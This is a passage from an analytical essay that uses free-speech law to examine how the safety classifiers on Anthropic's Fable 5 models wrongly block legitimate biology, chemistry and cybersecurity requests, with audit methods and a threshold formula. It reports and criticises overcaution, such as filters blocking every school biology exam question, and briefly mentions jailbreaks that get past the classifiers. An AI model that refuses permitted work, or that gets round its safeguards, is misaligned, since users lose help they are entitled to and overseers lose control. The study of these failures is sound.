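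| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing exploits, testing the security of industrial control systems | Block until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
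| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic also lists topics that these classifiers do not cover, such as online fraud, game cheating and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers block some of these topics.

Most of this gives users good notice. The categories name tasks that a security engineer would recognise, and the company gives a reason for each. It prohibits some things that defenders also do, such as evading antivirus software, because it thinks they help attackers much more than defenders. A user can disagree with that judgment, which would be impossible under a rule against "harmful cyber activity".

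The rule is weakest on finding vulnerabilities, the work that caused the dispute with the government. Anthropic treats a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to look for bugs doesn't know what it will find, or whether Kimi K2.7 would have found the same thing. The filter can't determine this when the request arrives either. Flaws also move from high-risk to low-risk as other companies release better models. In the same document, Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, to illustrate its scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would add nothing.

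The distinction makes sense as policy because it follows uplift. As a rule for individual requests, it resembles the "annoying" standard in Cincinnati, since it depends on facts that the person affected cannot know. Anthropic could make it clearer by publishing a regularly updated list of the kinds of flaw it considers high-risk, such as those that take several steps to exploit.

Anthropic says it expects to allow many low-risk requests and block a large fraction of them, but it doesn't say which. A security researcher can see that scanning a public website falls into this category and still not know whether Fable 5 will help. This uncertainty comes from the safety margin, so it would remain even if the category were perfectly defined.

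The third difficulty is permission. An authorised penetration test and a real break-in can involve the same steps. Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, and a message alone can't establish either. It therefore blocks the whole category, which is a clear but very broad rule.

Rules on speech are usually much looser. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), at a free speech think tank based at Vanderbilt University, led a review of eight AI companies and found that their restrictions on hate speech and disinformation were mostly vague and did not state a clear purpose. Yet when the team sent the companies' models 512 lawful but controversial prompts, outright refusals were rare, except from Alibaba's model. Vague rules therefore do not always lead to heavy blocking, but they let a company start blocking more without changing its policy, and they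 leave users no rule to cite if it does.

### The biology rule before and after August 2026

In legal terms, Fable 5's first biology rule was clear but overbroad. Anthropic blocked almost all biology, so a user could predict that nearly any biology question would go to a weaker model.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier for Fable 5. Its staff had written detailed exceptions for benign uses into the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers and drug developers still could not rely on Fable 5.

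In the company's own tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported the figure as a cut in blocks, intended to reduce false positives. The change did have that purpose, but the figure counts all fallbacks, correct or not. Very few people who ask about biology want to make a weapon, so nearly all the fallbacks that disappeared were probably wrongful blocks, and many of those that remain probably are too.

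The figure also combines the effects of two changes, because Anthropic narrowed the rule and also says the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. This matters for the next revision because a better classifier would let the company make fewer mistakes under the same rule, while narrowing the rule means allowing some requests it used to block.

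### One thousand biology requests under different rules

The wording of a rule can matter a lot, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000 biology requests, five of which are dangerous. A rule against all biology requests blocks all 1,000. A narrower rule against virology, toxicology and molecular design blocks 150, including four of the dangerous ones, but misses the fifth, which is about growing a harmful bacterium. The figure of 150 was chosen to match Anthropic's figure of an 85% cut in blocks, and the other numbers are guesses.

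The third rule in the table below adds a category for growing dangerous bacteria, which covers 20 more requests, including the fifth dangerous one. The fourth rule keeps that category but exempts 100 legitimate textbook questions about viruses and poisons.

| Rule | Requests blocked | Dangerous | Legitimate | Legitimate per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology | 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 199 |
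| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | 150 | 4 | 146 | 36.5 |
| Same, plus growing dangerous bacteria | 170 | 5 | 165 | 33 |
| Same, minus textbook questions | 70 | 5 | 65 | 13 |

Narrowing the rule from all biology to the three fields improves the ratio more than fivefold but lets one dangerous request through. Returning to the broad rule would stop that request along with 849 additional legitimate ones. Adding a category for dangerous bacteria would stop it along with only 19 legitimate ones.

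A judge would probably call even 36.5 to 1 lopsided, at least for a criminal law, but a developer might reasonably accept it for a harm as severe as an epidemic. The ratios depend heavily on how rare dangerous requests are. If only five in 10,000 requests were dangerous and the other proportions stayed the same, the first two ratios would be 1,999 to 1 and 374 to 1. The narrower rule's ratio would still be about five times lower.

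### Whether a clear rule helps people evade it

A developer might object that a precise public rule helps wrongdoers get around it. If Anthropic announces that Fable 5 will help with vaccines but not with virology, somebody working on a weapon will describe it as a vaccine. Legislatures have sometimes left fraud laws loosely worded for a similar reason, since swindlers keep inventing new schemes. But those laws usually require proof of intent to deceive, which protects honest people from the loose wording, and an input filter has no equivalent protection.

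The objection is right about exemptions that depend on what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to work on vaccines. An exemption that depends on the content of the answer is much harder to abuse. If Fable 5 explains blood test results to everyone, a wrongdoer who pretends to be a patient gets only what anyone else would get. Most of the exemptions Anthropic announced in August are of this second kind. The exception is the one for learning biology in "an educational context", which a person could fake by mentioning an exam.

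When an exemption is based on content, letting people know exactly where the line is does little harm. Marshall assumed that people are free to steer between lawful and unlawful conduct, which includes going right up to the boundary. If a developer cannot tolerate the requests just inside its line, it has put the line in the wrong place. Keeping the location secret will not fix that for long because, as SpeechMap observed, anyone can find it by sending requests. Secrecy also puts honest users at a greater disadvantage than attackers, since a nurse or a student is more likely to give up after one or two blocks.

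A developer can also publish the rule without revealing how the classifier detects violations. It can list the tasks it blocks but keep its training examples, scores and exact threshold private, since those would help someone find wording that scores just below the threshold. Anthropic has done roughly this for cybersecurity. It published the four categories but not the classifier, and it invited security researchers to report ways around the classifier on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

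A narrow rule will still have gaps, like the bacterium in the example above, and publishing the rule makes them easier to find. The developer can look for gaps by reviewing a sample of the requests that the filter allows, particularly those close to a blocked category, and add a specific new category for each gap it finds. Each addition requires new training examples and another round of testing. Anthropic needed several weeks for its August rewrite, and a wrongdoer could use a gap for at least that long. A developer therefore has some reason to keep a broader rule in the few fields where a single dangerous answer could be catastrophic.

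## Measuring how many legitimate requests are blocked

A developer that keeps a broad rule for the most dangerous fields should know how many legitimate requests the rule blocks. Companies and testers usually report this as a rate, which depends heavily on the denominator they choose.

### The choice of denominator

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests over 5,000 sessions, all from people who mean no harm. They include 1,000 biology requests, 100 of which sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about how anthrax spreads. The filter blocks 200 biology requests, including 80 of the alarming-sounding ones, and the blocks fall in 150 sessions. The developer could truthfully report that the filter blocked 0.2% of all requests, 20% of biology requests, or 80% of alarming-sounding biology requests, or that it affected 3% of sessions.

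| Denominator | Wrongful blocks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 200 of 100,000 requests | 0.2% |
| Sessions | 150 of 5,000 sessions | 3% |
| Requests in one field | 200 of 1,000 biology requests | 20% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 80 of 100 requests | 80% |

A company that wants to reassure the public will tend to quote the share of legitimate requests blocked across all traffic, but a biologist deciding whether to subscribe needs the rate for biology. The rate for legitimate requests that sound alarming is the hardest test of the classifier, since even a crude classifier can let recipes and tax questions through.

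Anthropic has published two figures that aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published at Fable 5's launch, reported that under 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Earlier in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their best system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The first figure is up to a hundred times larger, but that doesn't show that Fable 5's filters were more intrusive, because a session counts as affected if even one of its requests triggers the filter. If a filter flags each request with a probability of 0.05%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 requests is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The same filter could therefore produce both figures.

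Flags cluster within sessions, because someone who asks one biology question often asks several, and this lowers the session rate. Converting between the request rate and the session rate requires knowing how long the sessions were and how much the flags clustered.

Cunningham and colleagues' system looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters covered almost all of biology and much cybersecurity work. The earlier system ran in "shadow" mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anybody.

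Both figures include correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so the rate of wrongful blocks across all traffic is at most 0.05%. The rate within a single field could be higher. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and every flag fell there, the filter would flag 5% of biology requests.

### Error rates for Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Refusal rates differed widely between versions of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers on more data. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

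Those classifiers screened only for chemical weapons. When the team applied the same improved methods to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

The classifiers blocked legitimate chemistry questions more often than legitimate requests in general. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test that experts wrote at graduate level. The team also collected 1,000 real chatbot queries about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals across all conversations. The 3.4% figure may be too low, because the queries came from WildChat, a public collection of chats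 that the team had also used to set the classifiers' thresholds.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry. Among classifiers equally resistant to attack, they found that larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on both tests. The error rate should therefore fall as classifiers improve. Until it does, people with the hardest technical questions, who gain most from a powerful model, will also be wrongly blocked most often.

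There is no agreed standard for an acceptable rate of wrongful blocks. Sharma and colleagues thought an increase of 0.38 percentage points was low enough for practical use. The next year, Cunningham and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, wrote that this rate had limited the earlier system's viability. A few months later, Anthropic accepted far more wrongful blocks so it could release Fable 5.

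### Independent tests of Fable 5

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report, describes a small test of Fable 5's filters before Anthropic narrowed them. The tester sent the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, one at a time, asking only for the letter of the answer. The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8, tested the same way on the same questions, answered them all.

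| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics together | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium. Eleven of the 43 blocks were in virology, where the tester expected the filter to act. They still count as wrongful blocks here because an exam question about viruses is a legitimate request even if the rule covers it. Without virology, the rate would be 32 of 105, or 30%.

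The overall rate depends on which subjects the tester chose. Adding two more subjects like econometrics would have lowered it to 29%, and leaving out maths, philosophy and econometrics would have raised it to 57%. The 95% interval, about 28% to 45%, would be valid only if the 120 questions were a random sample of similar questions, which they were not. The rates for single subjects are more informative, although 15 questions per subject is very few.

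The report emphasizes that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects identically. The safer conclusion is that the filter didn't distinguish a school exam from the material it was supposed to guard, which is still a serious flaw.

The test has other limits. Few users ask multiple-choice questions, and Claude Code may add text that affects a classifier. The tester included no harmful requests, so the results cannot show how well the filter blocks them. The results also cover the filter at only one point in time. Anthropic's August rewrite, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, was meant to let through the kind of school biology that the filter had blocked every time.

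Larger tests show the same pattern. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several organisations that tried to score Fable 5 before it went offline in June. One of them, Vals AI, scored it in two ways on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters refused. The score fell to 55.56%, ranking 94th, when Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

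These two scores imply that the filter refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test questions. The lower bound is the gap between the scores, which consists of refused questions that Opus 4.8 went on to answer correctly. The upper bound comes from Fable 5's own score of 55.56%, since the remaining 44.4% includes both refusals and its own mistakes. Part of GPQA is physics, which the filters do not target, so the rate for chemistry and biology was presumably higher.

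Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The filters' effect looks negligible on this index but severe on GPQA, so a reader who saw only one of the two results would misjudge it.

Other testers recorded rates in between. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model does on its own, the filters diverted about 35% of tasks.

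The results conflicted most on cybersecurity. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its cybersecurity questions, but the small test had none in 15. The most likely explanation is that exam questions cover concepts, while the filter reacts to practical work, such as finding a flaw in a program. That would fit Anthropic's written rule, which allows teaching. If this explanation is right, an exam is a poor way to measure a cybersecurity filter.

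Testers could easily miss the blocks. According to DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they were grading. In the small test, Claude Code returned an error message instead of an answer, perhaps because the tester ran it from a script. Anyone measuring the burden on users should therefore record both whether the filter acted and what the user got afterwards.

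### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a report of the model's test results. That report, *System Card* (2026), gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests when testers used the model directly and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%, respectively.

The 0.01% rate covers only refusals that the model learned in training, because Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards on the public version. It therefore leaves out the filter, which stopped every school biology question. The card clearly states the test conditions, but anyone who copies the figure into a comparison of models will badly understate how often Fable 5's users had requests blocked.

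To test its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This measure is more informative than the share of all traffic blocked because it gives a rate for one field and uses real work. Its weakness is that the language model may have left out defensive work that looked aggressive, which a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

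Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not write exploits for them. As with the August biology update, outsiders can't tell how much came from a more accurate classifier. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a 60% cut could take the rate from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

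Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference in their scores shows how much performance the public safeguards take away. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's own results had Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, and paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap understates the number of blocks, because some of the interrupted tasks probably succeeded anyway.

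All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version again. A customer choosing a model now can't rely on a test of Fable 5 from June, or even on one of Fable 5.1.

### Refusals that come from training

The largest recent study of wrongful refusals, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers models without any separate filter. It tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four collections of prompts. Two language models, both also among those tested, sorted more than seven million responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The results for four of the models on OR-Bench, a collection that includes many harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones,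 illustrate the range.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests. That is too strong a conclusion from so few models, because the data are compatible with any correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41. The individual cases are more persuasive. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen and also gave far more unsafe answers, so frequent refusals don't show that a model is safe.

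The finding compares models from different companies, some of which did their safety training much better than others. It does not mean that a developer can reduce wrongful blocks without a tradeoff. Raising the blocking threshold of a single filter still lets through more harmful requests along with more legitimate ones.

The models also treated groups of people unequally. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall in ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about particular groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Protection against real abuse was also uneven. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model.

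Raw refusal rates can exaggerate differences in how a model treats prompts about different groups. If a collection contains more hateful prompts about one group than another, a model will refuse more prompts about that group even if it treats everyone alike. Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this, and the correction reached 2.2 points for one model. They suspect that the remaining differences come from safety training data that concentrates on the best-known kinds of prejudice, but they could not confirm this from the models' behaviour.

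These figures describe trained refusals, so they don't apply to Fable 5's classifiers, which look for biology and hacking and have no rule about ethnic groups. The method is still useful, because a biology filter might block a question in Hindi more often than the same question in English, or a nurse's blunt phrasing more often than a professor's, and an overall rate would hide the difference.

### What courts have counted

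American judges have at least once had to assess a filter's mistakes using real numbers. In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to block child pornography sites that officials identified. Most providers complied by blocking each site's IP address. Many websites share an address with thousands of unrelated sites, so the providers blocked those too.

In *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004), Judge Jan DuBois found that providers had blocked more than 1.19 million innocent websites in order to block fewer than 400 containing child pornography, or nearly 3,000 lawful sites for each unlawful one. He also found little evidence that the blocking law had reduced the abuse of children, since site owners and users could easily get around the blocks. He held that the law violated the First Amendment, both because it suppressed so much lawful speech and because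 it was a prior restraint without adequate procedures.

The choice of denominator would have mattered here too. The web had roughly 50 million sites in 2004, so Pennsylvania could have said that its law left about 98% of them unblocked. DuBois instead compared the number of lawful sites that were blocked with the number of unlawful sites that were blocked, which is close to how the Supreme Court later described overbreadth in *Hansen*.

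A developer should calculate the ratio of legitimate to harmful requests blocked, but interpret it carefully, because it worsens as harmful requests become rarer. If one request in ten million were harmful, a filter that caught every harmful request and wrongly blocked only 0.05% of the rest would block about 5,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one, a worse ratio than Pennsylvania's.

The Pennsylvania ratio was damning partly because the innocent sites shared only an address with the targets. A student's question about viruses at least resembles the requests a biology filter is meant to stop. The student also usually gets an answer from a weaker model, while visitors to the innocent sites got an error page.

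The EU's Court of Justice has looked instead at how well a filter distinguishes lawful from unlawful content. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland argued that Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive would force platforms to filter uploads and block lawful posts. The Court accepted that large platforms would have no real alternative to automatic filters, and that this limited freedom of expression, but it upheld the article because of its safeguards. One of its conditions was that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, because a filter that might not do so could block lawful communications and would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

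Kornelius, in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*, finds the same concern in two earlier rulings. In those cases, SABAM, a Belgian society that collects music royalties, wanted an internet provider and a social network to filter everything their users sent, and the Court refused. Kornelius concludes that platforms should block in advance only what is clearly illegal.

The Court set no percentage, and its ruling concerns filters that a law effectively requires, so it does not bind a developer that filters by choice. Asking a question about virology is also lawful. But the test shows why a developer needs to measure both how many harmful requests its filter misses and how many legitimate requests it blocks. A filter that stops 95% of harmful requests and 95% of legitimate requests in the same field barely distinguishes between them, and reporting only the first figure would hide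 this. Fable 5's original biology filter, which blocked nearly the whole field, had roughly this problem.

### How to audit a filter

An audit should produce numbers that a customer, a regulator or a critic can check and compare with the previous year's. The studies above suggest a procedure for this.

1. Decide what counts as a legitimate request before looking at any results. Include harmless requests that the written rule covers, but record them separately, so that readers can tell a bad rule from a bad classifier.

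2. Draw a random sample of real requests from all traffic, then a larger one from each field that the filter affects. A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to measure a rate of 0.05%, because it would contain only two or three flags. Within a field, where rates are much higher, 400 legitimate requests are enough to estimate the rate to within about five points.

3. Add harmless requests that closely resemble forbidden ones, and report them as a separate group. Mixing them with ordinary traffic gives a rate that depends mainly on how many the auditor chose to add.

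4. Send every request to the same model with the filter on and with it off. Take the filter's decision from the logs, and note whether the user got a full answer, a weaker model's answer or nothing.

5. Test harmful requests as well, and publish both error rates together. People who know the field should label the requests without seeing what the filter did. Two graders are better than one, particularly for harm. The two language models that Hasan and Biswas used as graders agreed almost perfectly about how often each model refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990), but only weakly about how often it gave harmful answers (0.356).

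6. Break the results down by subject, language and type of user, and give the counts and an interval for each. "Eleven of 15" tells readers how far to trust the figure, and "73%" does not.

7. Look for people who have stopped asking. A sample of requests cannot contain the ones that users gave up on, but the developer can check whether people blocked on a topic return to it as often as similar people whose requests went through.

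8. Repeat the audit whenever the rule, the threshold or the model changes. Keep some of the old requests, so that the new rate is comparable, and keep them away from the staff who train the classifier. When the rule has changed, score the new classifier against the old rule too, to show how much of any improvement came from the classifier.

An outside auditor would be more credible than the developer, but would need access to private conversations and to the unfiltered model. Data retention can also deter outside testers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement would have meant handing over its secret questions. A developer could avoid some of these problems by letting auditors run their own requests on systems that keep no record, and by having cleared reviewers label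 a sample of real conversations with names and other identifying details removed.

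## Setting the threshold between wrongful blocks and missed harms

A developer that has audited its filter knows roughly how many legitimate requests the filter blocks and how many harmful ones it misses. Whoever sets the threshold still decides, perhaps without noticing, how many wrongful blocks to accept to prevent one missed harm. Courts make a similar decision when they determine how sure a judge or jury must be before the state may punish somebody for speaking.

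### Who bears the risk of a mistake

In 1954 California began requiring veterans who claimed a property tax exemption to swear on the claim form that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign enemy. Lawrence Speiser, a Second World War veteran, crossed out the oath, and the assessor refused him the exemption. Even if a veteran signed, an assessor who doubted the oath could refuse the exemption, and the veteran then had to prove in court that he did not advocate either one.

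In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California could deny the tax exemption to veterans whose advocacy was criminal, and objected only to how the state identified them. Justice William Brennan wrote that every lawsuit has a "margin of error", and that the law protects one side from it by making the other side prove its case. A veteran who must prove that his speech was lawful will avoid saying anything an assessor might misread. Marshall took the phrase he used in *Grayned* about steering wide of the unlawful zone from this passage. The Court held that the state had to prove that the speech was criminal, and rejected the argument that ordinary tax procedures were good enough because only tax was at stake.

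The legal scholar Frederick Schauer built a general theory on this idea in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Because people know that courts make mistakes, some who would win their case keep quiet rather than risk losing it. No rule can remove these mistakes, so Schauer wanted rules that favour the less harmful kind. Youn writes in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action* (2013) that the doctrine assumes protecting too much speech generally does less harm than protecting too little.

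The Supreme Court has never said how much chilling makes a law unconstitutional. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, counted 110 of its free speech cases that use the word "chill", about 13% of the total, but found no test for this. They suspect that justices invoke the idea when it supports the result they want. A developer can therefore learn from the doctrine which kind of error a court would rather avoid, but not how many missed harms it would accept to prevent one wrongful block.

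The Court came closest to weighing the two errors openly in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician he had never met, including one that told her to die. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking after prosecutors showed that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, whatever he thought of them.

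The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people who fear being misunderstood, or fear the cost of a trial, may hold back remarks that are not threats at all. Prosecutors therefore have to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Kagan considered three standards: that he wanted to threaten, that he knew he was threatening, or that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that his words would be taken as a threat, which lawyers call recklessness. A more demanding standard protects more innocent speakers but also frees more people who made real threats. She chose recklessness, the least demanding of the three, and conceded, in a passage that First Amendment Watch quotes, that "something is lost on both sides".

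Kagan was in effect choosing among three thresholds. She had no figures for how many threats would go unpunished or how many harmless remarks people would hold back. A developer can at least partly estimate both numbers.

### Buffers on opposite sides of the line

Lawyers call the extra protection in *Counterman* breathing space. The best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a city official over a newspaper advertisement that contained several factual errors. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that officials cannot win such a case unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. False statements about officials have little value in themselves, but the Court protects some of them so that newspapers will print true stories they might struggle to prove.

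In free speech law, breathing space protects some worthless speech so that valuable speech is safer, while Anthropic's safety margin blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company says it set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably harmless, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. It made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and it kept a margin in biology when it narrowed that filter in August.

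Both buffers also limit the damage from mistakes near the boundary. If a court wrongly punishes a speaker just outside the breathing space, that speaker was at least reckless. Anthropic similarly argues that most jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the classifier's boundary, so with a wide margin the user gets an answer that was harmless anyway. Anthropic says the technique that Amazon's researchers found was a jailbreak of this kind. With no margin, a trick of the same strength might have reached something dangerous.

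The safety margin puts the burden on the user, much as California put it on veterans in *Speiser*. That was hard to defend because the worst result of wrongly granting a tax exemption was that a few disloyal veterans paid less tax. Wrongly allowing a request for a working attack on a hospital would do much more harm. The margin should favor whichever error does less harm, and it should be wider when the difference in harm is greater.

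### The cut-off formula

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_b the cost of a wrongful block and C_m the cost of a missed harm. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the developer blocks the request, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_b. If the developer answers, the expected cost is *p* × C_m. Blocking is cheaper when

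*p* × C_m > (1 − *p*) × C_b

Moving both terms in *p* to the left gives *p* × (C_b + C_m) > C_b, so the developer should block when

*p* > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so the units can be anything.

| Cost of a wrongful block (C_b) | Cost of a missed harm (C_m) | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
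| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

The top two rows roughly match the standards courts use. In most civil lawsuits, a party wins if its claim is more likely true than not, a cut-off of 50% that treats the two errors as equally bad. For criminal cases, William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, cites a 1969 survey in which American judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 89% on average, though few of the judges asked replied.

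Blackstone's ratio is a moral judgement, and scholars still dispute it. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that nobody has given a fully persuasive justification for it, partly because favouring defendants affects the politics of criminal justice in ways that could cancel the benefit. Radford similarly argues that innocent defendants may gain little from a stricter standard of proof if legislators respond with longer sentences. A filter's threshold also changes how people behave. Blocked users may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and one well-publicised miss may lead officials to demand a stricter filter.

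A developer who thinks a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block should block a request once the probability of harm reaches about 0.1%. But if a wrongdoer could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, failing to block the request adds almost no harm, and the threshold rises towards 100%.

The developer also has to turn the classifier's score into a probability. For a score of 0.9, for example, it can have experts judge a sample of past requests that scored about 0.9 and use the share that were harmful. This takes a lot of labelling because the probabilities that matter are low. At a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones.

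### Why a milder block justifies a wider filter

A wrongful block harms the user less when the system uses a fallback instead of refusing. If the harm is a tenth as large, the cut-off for blocking falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%, and the developer should block many more requests.

A tenth is only a guess, and the true figure depends on the task. On Agents' Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it completed itself and 17.6% on tasks its filters diverted to Opus 4.8. If the two groups were equally difficult, which they may not have been, diverted users kept about three-quarters of the value. A block with the fallback then did about a quarter as much harm as a block without it, rather than a tenth, and the cut-off should be about 0.02%.

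Suppose that 2,000 requests a day are above the 0.1% cut-off and 30,000 are above 0.01%. A developer that refuses outright should block 2,000 requests, which burdens users by 1 unit each, or 2,000 units in total. A developer that uses a fallback should block 30,000, at 0.1 units each, or 3,000 units in total. The fallback interrupts fifteen times as many requests and burdens users 50% more overall. If the estimates are right, each extra block still prevents more expected harm than the burden it adds.

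Emerson feared the same tendency in licensing because stopping someone took so little effort. A developer that wants a wide safety margin benefits from a low estimate of C_b, the loss from a wrongful block, and can easily produce one because users rarely report what they lost. The California Supreme Court made a similarly low estimate before *Speiser* reached the U.S. Supreme Court, when it ruled that losing a tax exemption was not a substantial burden on speech. A developer should therefore measure the loss separately in each field, by giving the same work to both models, rather than use one figure for every block.

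### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of them. The table shows the effect of two rates of wrongful blocking. The 0.38% rate is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their improved classifiers, and 0.05% is the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged.

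| | Wrongful-block rate of 0.38% | Wrongful-block rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked each day | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one | 400 | 53 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.25% | 1.9% |

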